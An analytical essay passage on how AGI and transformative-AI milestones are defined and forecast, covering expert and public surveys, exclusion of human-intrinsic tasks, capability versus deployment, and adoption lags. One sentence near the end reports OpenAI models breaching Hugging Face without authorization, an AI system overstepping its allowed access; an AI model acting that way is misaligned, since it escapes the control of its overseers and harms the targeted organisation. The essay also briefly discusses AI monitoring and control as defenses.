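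The median answers were a 54 percent chance by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. When GovAI combined the answers using the 2016 expert survey's method, the forecast reached 50 percent in 2026. The researchers who saw the same exclusion clause a year later put the 50 percent point at 2060. That 34-year gap between groups who saw the same clause is much larger than any effect of wording in Zhang and colleagues' data, though some of it may be because the public was asked about a worker who is easier to match.

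GovAI also doubted that differences in definition explained why the public expected the milestone so much sooner than experts did. The gap seemed too large for that, and an online pilot survey in 2017 had produced similarly early dates. GovAI says the pilot used the 2016 experts' definition, but the wording it prints describes an easier milestone, computers with "the intelligence of an average human being". The pilot is therefore weak evidence that the public would have given early dates under the experts' definition.

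This survey's definition had no exclusion clause, so it is more useful for comparison with the 2018 survey of the public, whose definition had one. Respondents gave the milestone a 44 percent chance of arriving within ten years, compared with 54 percent in 2018. An exclusion clause should raise the probability, and the 2018 figure was higher, but the surveys also recruited people differently, took place a year apart and differed in the rest of their wording, which could also explain the gap. The fifty-year figures were closer, at 83 percent compared with 88 percent in 2018.

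## Whether tasks that call for a human should be excluded

If a definition requires machines to do every task, a single task that only a human can do by definition will keep the milestone from ever being reached. Peer support is one such task, because a machine can't have recovered from alcoholism. Machines can't finish the whole list before they have done its hardest item, so for any date *t*,

*P*(every task by *t*) ≤ *P*(hardest task by *t*) = 0.

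If the milestone included tasks that call for a human, forecasters who noticed this would have to answer "never", however able machines became. Others would give a date, so the combined forecast would partly depend on how many respondents had noticed the problem.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell calls services such as concerts "human-intrinsic", because employing human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert. Trammell suggests that this might rule out full automation of labor "from first principles", whatever date AI researchers give for it. But those researchers were told to ignore the advantages of being human. Machines can reach their milestone while people still buy tickets to hear human pianists, so Trammell's objection applies only to forecasts that human work will end.

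A 90 percent threshold would also make the milestone reachable, but it allows failures of every kind. An exclusion clause can be more precise if it covers only obstacles that no improvement in machines could remove. If the people concerned would still want a human after seeing convincing proof that a machine does the work as well as a good human worker, the human's advantage is intrinsic and the definition should exclude the task. Otherwise, they want a human because machines lack the ability, because they don't trust machines, or because nobody has proved that machines can do the work. A lack of ability should count against the machine. A lack of trust only slows adoption, so forecasters should ignore it and keep the task on the list. If only proof is missing, the machine may already qualify, and someone needs to test it.

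### Four reasons to require a human

Whether a legal requirement for a human makes being human an intrinsic advantage depends on why legislators imposed it. Illinois limits AI therapy to protect people from unqualified providers, a reason that would no longer apply once a machine had proved that it was qualified. A rule that lawmakers must be human may rest on the belief that citizens should govern each other, and improvements in machines would not affect that belief.

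People may also want someone to hold accountable. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind separates moral reasons that depend on outcomes from those that depend on how the work is done. Someone who wants human judges because they explain their decisions well should accept a machine that explains its decisions better. Better explanations wouldn't answer the objection that only a person can bear responsibility for a prison sentence, although Susskind expects even people who hold this view to waver if machines' results become good enough. Compensation is easier to arrange, since a company can pay for its machine's mistakes just as a hospital pays for its surgeons'. Even if a human must answer for the sentence, a machine could still study the case and recommend one, so those tasks remain included.

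A buyer may prefer a human maker even when the product is identical. Adam Ozimek's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, mentions a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. It was a perfect visual copy, so a lack of skill can't explain the owner's disappointment. But the owner wanted a painting by Picasso in particular, which is different from preferring any human painter to a machine.

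Some work is valued because a person does it. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments could survive. Machines now play far better than any human, but spectators still want to watch people play. By the end of 2022, chess was more popular than at any time since 1972, according to a New York Times report that Susskind quotes. The milestone therefore counts winning at chess, which machines can do, but excludes being a human champion. The same distinction applies to athletes.

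Priests and companions are harder to classify. Whether a machine could perform a sacrament depends on religious doctrine, so believers will disagree. For companions, Susskind distinguishes understanding someone's feelings, which machines increasingly do well, from sharing them, on which Susskind sees no progress. A machine might satisfy a lonely person who wants to be understood, but someone who wants a friend to feel something for them would have to believe that the machine had feelings, and better conversation alone may not convince them.

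### A therapist, a concert performer and a primary-school teacher

The milestone counts a therapist's work with clients, from assessing them to choosing what to say, and excludes only the value of knowing that a person is listening. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* reports users' complaints about a chatbot for stress. A forecaster should ignore one user's dislike of "the fact that it was not a real person", but should count another's view that it was "mimicking empathy but not quite getting there", because that is a complaint about ability.

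Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, measured both which source of empathy people preferred and how they rated the messages. In three studies, participants imagined situations such as a father's sudden death, chose whether to receive a caring message from a human or from ChatGPT, and rated the message they got. In the fourth, they described their own experiences. Every message came from the source the participant had chosen.

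| Participants and situations | Number | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers, imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Students, imagined situations | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Students, imagined situations, selected human messages | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Online volunteers, their own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

People preferred humans even though they rated the AI's messages higher, so the preference doesn't depend on humans being better at the task. But the preference is fairly weak, since people still chose AI about four times in ten. In the third study, the human messages came from trained crisis responders and from volunteers whose writing had earned high ratings, and the AI's lead almost disappeared. A machine that easily beats an average volunteer may therefore only match a professional. Short messages from strangers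 are also very different from months of therapy with someone the client knows.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes an earlier experiment in which AI messages generally made people feel better supported than human ones, but the two did equally well when both were accurately labeled. Under an exclusion clause, a forecaster would ignore what the AI lost by being labeled and judge it to be ahead.

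A concert pianist's ability to learn the score, play it expressively and respond to the other musicians still counts toward the milestone, but the pleasure of watching a person do something difficult does not. Researchers could test the pianist's skills by putting a human and a machine behind a screen and having an audience judge the music.

The history of music shows why definitions shouldn't exclude whole occupations. The player piano dates from 1895, yet more than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, which Economic Innovation Group says is the most since 1850. A reader replied that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about 55 percent as many musicians per person as in 1900. Recorded sound replaced the musicians who accompanied silent films, because audiences had come to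 see the film, but it did not replace musicians in concert halls and bars, where they were part of the attraction. The same pianist could have worked in both places, so the job title doesn't show whether being human matters. Live music may also have survived partly because of a technical limit, since a recording can't respond to an audience.

A primary-school teacher's job is the hardest of the three to divide, because children, parents and the authorities may all want a human for different reasons.

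| Part of the job | What stays in the count | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Planning lessons and marking work | All of it | Nothing |
| Explaining fractions and noticing who is lost | All of it | Nothing |
| Keeping order and watching the playground | Preventing fights and accidents | Any rule that a human adult must be present |
| Comforting an upset child | Noticing the problem and responding well | The child's wish for a person |
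| Being an adult whom the child looks up to | Setting a good example | The child's wish to grow up like that adult |

Understanding AI's *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI* says nannying is the clearest case of a job for which most parents will want a human, because babies want and need contact with other people. It predicts the same, to some extent, for elementary-school teachers. This prediction combines a preference with a claim about child development. If children taught by machines learned to read but not to make friends, the machines would have failed at part of the job. A forecaster should ignore that failure only if better teaching by the machines could not have prevented it.

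### What people will pay for a human

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. They did not have to spend any money, so their answers are better evidence of what they approve of than of what they would buy.

Labelling experiments come closer to comparing humans with equally skilled machines, because everyone sees the same work and researchers change only what they say about its maker. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many such experiments. Participants liked a painting less and rated it lower for beauty, profundity and worth when they believed AI had made it. Other experiments found similar effects for music and for the credibility of news headlines. The quality of the work can't explain these differences, but participants lose nothing by giving a lower rating.

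Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested the preference with real payments in three studies with 1,025 participants. Amateurs and creative professionals designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. Other games came from an AI that wrote its own instructions. Buyers named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of a basic version. The researchers then drew a random price, and buyers paid it only if it was no higher than their maximum, so it was in their interest to state what the game was worth to them.

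In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for games by amateurs. Some buyers knew who had designed each game and others did not. If buyers valued human designers for their own sake, the AI's lead should have shrunk when they knew. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.79). Buyers who did not know couldn't guess, since on average they gave AI-designed games a 59.3 percent chance of being human-designed and human-designed games 58.2 percent. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

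This is good evidence against a general premium for human work, but the human designers also used AI to write the code. Buyers were choosing between some human involvement and none, so a game made without AI might still have earned a premium. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that their result may not extend to music and books, where a few stars dominate, or to cases where buyers know the maker personally.

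Part of the premium for human art may be a premium for rarity. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy made a human-made print 44 percent more valuable, but an AI-made print only 21 percent more valuable. People apparently assumed that an AI could always make another copy, even when told there was only one. If so, the AI print was worth less partly because buyers had no proof that it would stay unique, and that part of the gap does not reflect an intrinsic advantage of human artists.

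These results fit the assessment in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) that evidence for a human premium exists only "in bounded domains". There is less evidence about services. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median respondent would pay $2 a month for AI help with mental health and emotional support, $5 for help with learning and $8.99 for help at work. These stated amounts don't show why respondents would pay so little for emotional support from AI. But respondents who trusted AI more were more likely to pay for a monthly service, so some of the reluctance may come from a lack of trust, which could fade.

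Tastes can also change as machines improve. Susskind doubts that people would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better machines became, and thinks they might even come to value some art because a machine made it. An exclusion based on preferences therefore needs a date, as one based on law does.

### What the milestone implies about unemployment

Society may keep people in some jobs after machines can do the work. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) calls these jobs "nostalgic", gives priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and says they could sustain demand for human labor forever. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) instead considers keeping people in work for the social connections and political stability it can bring. It concludes that a government should encourage work for these benefits, but that society might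 eventually do better by providing them in other ways. Korinek and Juelfs would phase out work gradually as machines reduce the value of labor, starting with people who are less productive and less satisfied with their jobs. A definition doesn't need to exclude jobs that exist only for the workers' benefit, because being human gives no advantage in doing them and the instruction to ignore adoption already covers the decision to keep them.

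A job's survival is weak evidence that people want a human to do it. Economic Innovation Group argues that ordering and payment tablets automated waiters' work more than a decade ago, yet the United States has 1.9 million waiters. But a tablet can't carry plates or clear a table, so restaurants may employ waiters partly because tablets do only some of the job. Fortune (2026) reports that the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo rejects the common assumption that only the most creative and deeply human work will survive. Some work may stay with people because it is not important enough to automate.

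Excluded work could nevertheless become a large part of the economy. The Forethought essay shows how with a simple model in which a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods *K* and human services *L* is

*u*(*K*, *L*) = 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>).

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, which is 10*e*<sup>−*K*</sup> for machine-made goods and *e*<sup>−*L*</sup> for human services. The share of spending that goes to human services is therefore

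*s* = *L*e<sup>−*L*</sup> / (*L*e<sup>−*L*</sup> + 10*K*e<sup>−*K*</sup>).

Suppose each person has one unit of human services and machines become more productive:

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

The share of human services grows because people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them. The services themselves become no better or more plentiful.

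Trammell doubts that this will happen, because companies keep inventing new things to buy. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today as new drinks appeared, even though its maker could limit the supply. Human services also take time, and people would give up more by spending an evening at a concert if machines offered something much better to do. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of American GDP.

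Imas considers a broader group of services, including education, care, hospitality and therapy, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on these services, so Imas expects the services' share of spending to grow as AI makes other goods cheap. The 50 million figure counts whole jobs, including all of a teacher's marking, so it overstates how much work depends on being done by a human. In a comment on the essay, Trammell replied that what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what people will buy when new products exist. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers.

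This dispute matters because a milestone that excludes some work could be reached whether that work made up 1 percent of spending or most of it, so nobody can infer the amount of unemployment from the milestone alone. The inference would be weak even if no task called for a human. Susskind explains that people could still have jobs if machines were better at everything, because it would make economic sense to use machines where their advantage was greatest and people for some of the rest. Those jobs might not pay enough to live on.

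### Hidden failures and circular definitions

Excluding tasks that call for a human can hide a machine's lack of social skill. If a class ignores a robot teacher, its developer may say that children only listen to humans, when the robot actually explains things badly and doesn't notice that they are bored. The developer should have to prove that claim about children before anyone excludes the task. To test it, an experienced teacher could secretly control the robot for some lessons while the children believed it was acting on its own. If they listened to the teacher's lessons, the fault would lie with the robot's software. If they ignored those too, it might be because they believed a machine was teaching them, though a clumsy body or an unpleasant voice could have the same effect.

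Excluding tasks can also make a forecast circular. Economic Innovation Group (2026) introduced a podcast interview with Ozimek as a conversation about what AI "cannot do, by definition". If forecasters put every task that machines fail at into this category, the milestone only requires machines to do what they can already do. But an exclusion need not be circular. Machines play chess better than any human champion, so the reason for excluding human chess championships can't be that machines fail at chess.

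Publishing a list of excluded tasks before anyone makes a forecast would guard against both problems. Each entry should give the reason for the exclusion, the part of the task that still counts and the date of the decision. Two researchers whose work MIT Sloan describes have rated all of the roughly 19,000 tasks in O\*NET for their reliance on human characteristics such as empathy, judgment and hope, so a list of this length is manageable. But their criteria would not suit an exclusion list, because judgment is an ability and a machine that lacks it should fail.

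Forecasters could also give one date with the excluded work removed and another with it counted as work that machines can't do. The comparison is useful only if the threshold is below 100 percent, because otherwise the date without exclusions is always "never". Suppose the milestone is that machines can do the work behind 90 percent of consumer spending in that year. Three invented forecasters agree about the technology but not about what people will buy:

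| Forecaster's view of human-only work | Date with it removed | Date with it counted |
|---|---|---|
| It will stay near 1 percent of spending | 2040 | 2041 |
| It will grow to 8 percent | 2040 | 2052 |
| It will soon exceed 10 percent and stay there | 2040 | Never |

All three agree on the first date, but their second dates show that they disagree about how much work will be left for people.

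## Potential, deployment or effects: which of them the milestone should track

Researchers at Google DeepMind would date the milestone by what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Other writers date it by AI's effects on work and the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no definition of AGI marks a useful milestone.

### Potential without deployment

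*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) examines nine earlier definitions and proposes six principles for a good one. Under the fourth, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", a system that has shown it can do the required tasks well enough is AGI, even if its developer never releases it. A definition that follows this principle can require machines to be capable of replacing a certain share of workers, but not to have already replaced them.

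Their main reason for not requiring deployment is that it depends on law and public acceptance as well as technology. Requiring it could also be unsafe. Researchers can test in an isolated environment whether a system can deceive people or do advanced biochemistry, and shouldn't have to release it to find out.

To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, systems must be "highly autonomous" and must "outperform humans" at most work that has economic value. Morris and colleagues criticize this definition, arguing that a system has to be in use before it can produce economic value. Their criticism depends on how one reads "outperform". If it means doing the work better in a test, the definition concerns ability too, because a machine could beat lawyers at drafting contracts in a blind trial before anyone bought a contract from it.

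"Potential" also differs slightly from feasibility, because it requires an existing system that has demonstrated the ability and sets no limit on cost. In the earlier example, the contract-drafting machine shows its potential in 2027, when it costs five times as much as the lawyer. The date would be the same if it cost a thousand times as much.

The framework grades systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. The examples are ratings from 2023.

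| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online platforms that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
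| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

From level 2 upward, the scale compares a machine with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system must reach the standard on most non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most", but they say it will probably be very high, though below 100 percent. They think many existing definitions of AGI correspond to the Competent level, while OpenAI's is closer to Virtuoso. Two people who announce AGI could therefore mean systems two levels apart.

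Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that leaving out physical tasks fits badly with the framework's aim of being a neutral common language. Morris and colleagues mention that machines' physical abilities lag behind their other abilities. This lag makes the omission convenient but is a poor justification for it, because any milestone arrives sooner if it leaves out what machines do badly.

The framework also lacked a test for placing systems on its scale. Google DeepMind returned to measurement in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels.

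### How use affects a test of potential

Morris and colleagues take some account of use in their framework. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, because it draws better than most people, but suspect that it is only Competent in practice, since most users can't write the instructions that get the best results. They conclude that tests should measure "deployed rather than idealized performance", which seems to contradict the fourth principle.

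Researchers could measure a system's performance in realistic use before it is released, by recruiting ordinary people to use it and grading the results. But the definition of the milestone would have to state who operates the machine, since DALL-E 2 could reach the Expert level when a specialist uses it and fall short when anyone else does.

The human baseline is harder to separate from adoption. Morris and colleagues suggest judging a self-driving car against a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace. Suppose drivers without aids have ten crashes over a certain distance, drivers with aids have six and the self-driving car has eight. The car passes while few people have the aids and fails once most people do, although it drives no worse than before. Comparing the car with drivers who have the equipment typical of a fixed year, such as 2026, would prevent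 this.

A separate scale describes the role that people give the machine.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Ability that probably makes it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
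| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and people guide it or do parts of the task | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works on its own | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still choose a lower one. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a learner will need a car without automation to take a driving test. The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter combines capability with autonomy. If a hospital let a Virtuoso system give advice only when a doctor asked, the system would be highly capable but have little autonomy, and it is unclear whether it would qualify as AGI under the charter. The answer should depend on whether the system could work alone, because otherwise the hospital's policy would determine whether the system was AGI.

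### Milestones defined by effects

Transformative AI is the best-known milestone based on effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization deciding how much attention to give AI risk, so the size of the effect mattered more than any resemblance to human intelligence. Open Philanthropy later stressed in a note that this is a far larger change than people usually mean when they call a technology transformative.

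Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways.

| Way to qualify | What the AI must be able to do | What must happen in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Everything human scientists need to do to develop a new technology, without human help | People eventually credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition |
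| Work | Tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of wages, worldwide in 2016, unaided and at roughly human cost | Nothing |
| AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons | Whatever is needed to have the effect | The technology is the main driver of such a transition |

The second row is a feasibility milestone much like HLMI, but it requires a smaller share of tasks. Its two versions could be reached at very different times. If the best-paid fifth of the world's workers earned half of all wages, machines that could do only those workers' jobs would roughly meet the wage threshold, even though they could not do the other four-fifths of jobs. Many of those well-paid jobs would be in offices, so the wage version might not require robots.

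A definition based on effects can include machines that lack most human abilities. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads scientific papers, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It might be unable to run a shop or comfort a child, and would not meet any strict definition of AGI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that terms such as "human-level AI" imply that human-like or general systems deserve most of the concern.

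However, nobody can confirm the milestone until long afterward. Growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent a year and was exceptional because it lasted for decades. Suppose AI raises an economy's growth from 1 percent a year to 2.5 percent. After five years the economy is about 8 percent larger than it would have been, which an ordinary boom might explain, but after fifty years it is more than twice as large.

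This creates a gap between when the event happens and when anyone can score the forecast. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance that somebody would develop transformative AI within 20 years. A system built in 2035 might meet the rough definition because of its effect on the economy by 2070, but nobody would know that in 2036. The clause about work avoids this problem because it does not depend on later effects.

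Forecasters can also predict an effect directly, without deciding which system counts as transformative. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* describes a survey of nearly 200 economists, AI professionals, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. They forecast the share of American adults who are working or looking for work. The government publishes this figure regularly, so the forecasts will be easy to check. But the share also changes for other reasons, such as an aging population, so a correct forecast wouldn't prove that AI caused the change.

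### A displacement threshold with feasibility questions

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) sets a more specific threshold, which is met when AI transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. Taken literally, this threshold concerns adoption, because AI must be in use to replace anyone.

A 2018 survey at three AI conferences received 164 complete responses. Respondents estimated when it would be feasible for AI to do a given share of the tasks that people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The questionnaire did not mention transformative AI or replacement. The table shows the median estimate of the number of years until the chance of this reached 50 percent.

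| Share of paid tasks | Specialized systems working collectively | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

Respondents gave separate dates for different shares of tasks, instead of one date for every task. This let more of them give a usable forecast, at least for the lower threshold. Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer so late that the researchers counted it as "never". All fifteen did so for 99 percent of tasks, but only five did so for 50 percent.

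However, the answers do not show when respondents expected the threshold in the definition to be reached. A respondent who expected machines to be able to do half of all paid tasks by 2028 might have expected them to replace people in half of all work by 2060, or never. The journal version of the survey, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), uses the term "labor-displacing AI" instead of "transformative AI". Like "full automation of labor", the new term makes it easy to mistake a forecast of ability for a forecast of adoption.

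### Machines that change the process

In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis points out that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over the tasks a worker used to do. Word processors largely displaced typists, although they could not feed paper into a typewriter, change a ribbon, or do some of the other things a typist could, such as give a frank opinion of a letter. Both kinds of forecast tend to assume instead that a machine takes over the worker's tasks.

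A task-by-task comparison would have missed the word processor's effect on typists' jobs. Employers tested typists on speed and errors per page, but a word processor can't type by itself, so it would have scored close to zero on a list of a typist's tasks. The occupation shrank anyway, because word processors made typing and correcting so easy that people who used to dictate letters began to type their own.

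HLMI has the same limitation because it also compares machines with workers task by task. Suppose companies adopt software that lets buyers and sellers choose from a library of agreed terms, so that most deals no longer need a new contract. Lawyers would lose that work even though no machine could draft a contract. Conversely, clients might still pay lawyers to negotiate contracts that a machine drafts perfectly, because drafting was never the main service they paid for.

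This is a strong reason not to predict employment from a list of tasks that machines can do. It is a weaker objection to using the list to measure ability, because the word processor could not do the typist's job. Davis goes further and argues that the only useful measures of a word processor's quality are users' satisfaction and profits. Both require users, so by this standard nobody could judge some kinds of machine before people adopt them.

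### The case against any AGI milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the search for a better threshold. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay published after the release of OpenAI's o3, they compare AGI with the first nuclear weapon. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and the weapon changed the war at once. By contrast, they think no level of AI ability stands out as the important one, and they expect that reaching any particular level will have no immediate effect on the economy.

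Their argument about the economy rests on how slowly earlier technologies spread. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to transform production, because companies had to develop useful products, train workers and reorganize, and governments had to adapt laws. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, the longer paper behind the essay, therefore separates progress in AI methods, applications and adoption, and argues that each moves at its own pace. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide adoption into two stages. In early adoption, people use AI for things they can easily try, such as making a simple app. In the later stage, adaptation, they change what they do because AI exists.

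Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves a given problem, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. They find both in Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI". Proving new theorems is a capability, but to order materials and direct experiments, a system needs somebody to give it access and authority. They conclude that no level of capability by itself puts AI beyond human control.

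They apply this to OpenAI's definition with the example of a medical researcher. Society will not let AI run large medical experiments on people by itself, so AI can't outperform a human researcher at the whole job, however able it is. They therefore consider it a category error to test in a laboratory whether AI outperforms people at their jobs. An instruction to consider feasibility and ignore legal restrictions answers much of this objection. Researchers could still test whether AI designs better trials and interprets the results more accurately than a human researcher.

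They also argue that no test can imitate the complexity of real workplaces, so nobody will know whether AI could automate real work, even in theory, until it has spread everywhere. This claim is harder to answer, and if it is true, feasibility can't be measured before adoption. But trying a machine in a random sample of workplaces might be enough. With 200 workplaces, researchers could estimate the share where it succeeds to within about seven percentage points. However, a fair trial might take a year of adjustments in each workplace, and the firms that agreed to take part might be unusually well organized.

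Researchers disagree about how much adjustment each workplace needs. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organizations, which limits how fast it can spread. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, asks whether better AI might apply what it learns in areas with plentiful data to areas with little. If it could, it would need less practice in each firm, and the lag between ability and adoption would shrink as ability grew.

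### How far use lags behind ability

Recent data support part of the argument about slow diffusion. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026.

| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use some AI | 69% |
| Firms that expect to use some within three years | 75% |
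| Executives' own use of AI | 1.5 hours a week |
| Executives who saw no effect on their firm's employment over the past three years | More than 90% |
| Executives who saw no effect on its productivity | 89% |
| Expected effect on employment over the next three years | −0.7% |
| Expected effect on productivity over the next three years | +1.4% |

AI had reached most firms quickly but had changed little inside them. Diffusion therefore looks fast if one counts the firms that use AI at all, but slow if one counts the work it has changed. Yotzov and colleagues suspect that the Census Bureau's much lower figure of 18 percent comes partly from asking employees who don't know how their firm uses AI. They recruited most of their respondents through central banks, often by telephone, to make sure they were executives.

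The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gives a rough idea of the gap between feasibility and displacement. In 2018, their median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5 percent of paid tasks, and would be able to do 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50 percent around the start of 2026, when the survey of executives ended. If that forecast was right and machines had replaced people as soon as they could, they would have taken over half of all paid tasks by then. But nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment, and on average the executives expected it to fall by less than 1 percent by about 2029.

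The 2018 respondents may have been too optimistic about feasibility, which would make the true gap smaller. But the gap would have to be many times smaller for a feasibility date to be a good guide to employment.

These data can't show that diffusion will take decades. ChatGPT had been available for only about three years, so we would expect small effects whether the full process takes ten years or forty. The executives were also describing the AI of 2025. Their year-ahead forecasts of sales and staffing have been fairly accurate, but most of those forecasts concerned ordinary business conditions, and AI has improved a good deal since they answered.

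### Where a few users are enough

The slow spread of AI through the economy matters less when a few users can cause great harm. Suppose ten million people have access to a model that can break into hospital computers, and one in a million of them wants to use it for that. There would be ten attackers whether 10 percent of firms had adopted AI or 70 percent. The attackers wouldn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for new regulations.

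This problem is worse if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no country can keep a long lead in AI. In the AI Snake Oil essay, they argue that knowledge and capabilities spread quickly, and they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If so, attackers may obtain a dangerous ability within about a year of its first appearance in a laboratory, and knowing when it first appeared would help anyone who has to protect a hospital.

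The distinction between capability and power is also less reassuring here. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses have strong reasons not to use AI without oversight, and that regulation can add to them, but criminals don't have these reasons. A system can also gain power without anyone granting it, as happened when OpenAI models breached Hugging Face without authorization. Their distinction is still useful, because better isolation might have contained equally capable models. But the developer would have needed to know how capable the models were to isolate them properly.

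*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's longer paper, accepts that benchmarks can mislead, that capable systems may be unreliable and that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The objection is strongest for harms that do not depend on wide adoption.

AI research is another activity in which wide adoption may not matter. The companies that build the most capable systems can use them to develop the next ones without waiting for other industries to adopt them first. If this greatly sped up progress, a capability used by only a few laboratories could change the whole forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has its own bottlenecks, including the cost of computing, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas. They also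 expect the results to spread only as fast as people can adopt them, however fast the methods improve. But they concede that they could be wrong about AI's ability to speed up its own development, and they want early-warning systems for such acceleration.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan gave this possibility more weight. Normal Tech's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announces a nonprofit research organization, STABL, and places its outlook on a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that change. Some people expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, while others treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and plan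 to test regularly whether it can do open-ended research.

They accept that people who want to misuse advanced AI will have access to it, so they propose a broader set of defenses: improving the monitoring and control of AI systems, securing critical infrastructure, and preparing society to recover when those defenses fail. They call this last kind of preparation resilience and consider it the most neglected. This approach still requires forecasting capabilities, because a hospital that has to replace its computer systems before attackers can break into them needs some idea of how long it has.

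Normal Tech also treats the obstacles to adoption as things people can change. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, regulators could look for faster ways to test them. The lag between capability and effect therefore depends partly on policy, and forecasters can't date the effects by adding a standard number of decades to the date of the capability. If a forecaster expects a capability between 2029 and 2033, and its main economic effects 5 to 40 years later, those effects could arrive at any time from 2034 to 2073. Knowing exactly when the capability will arrive would shorten that 39-year range by only four years.

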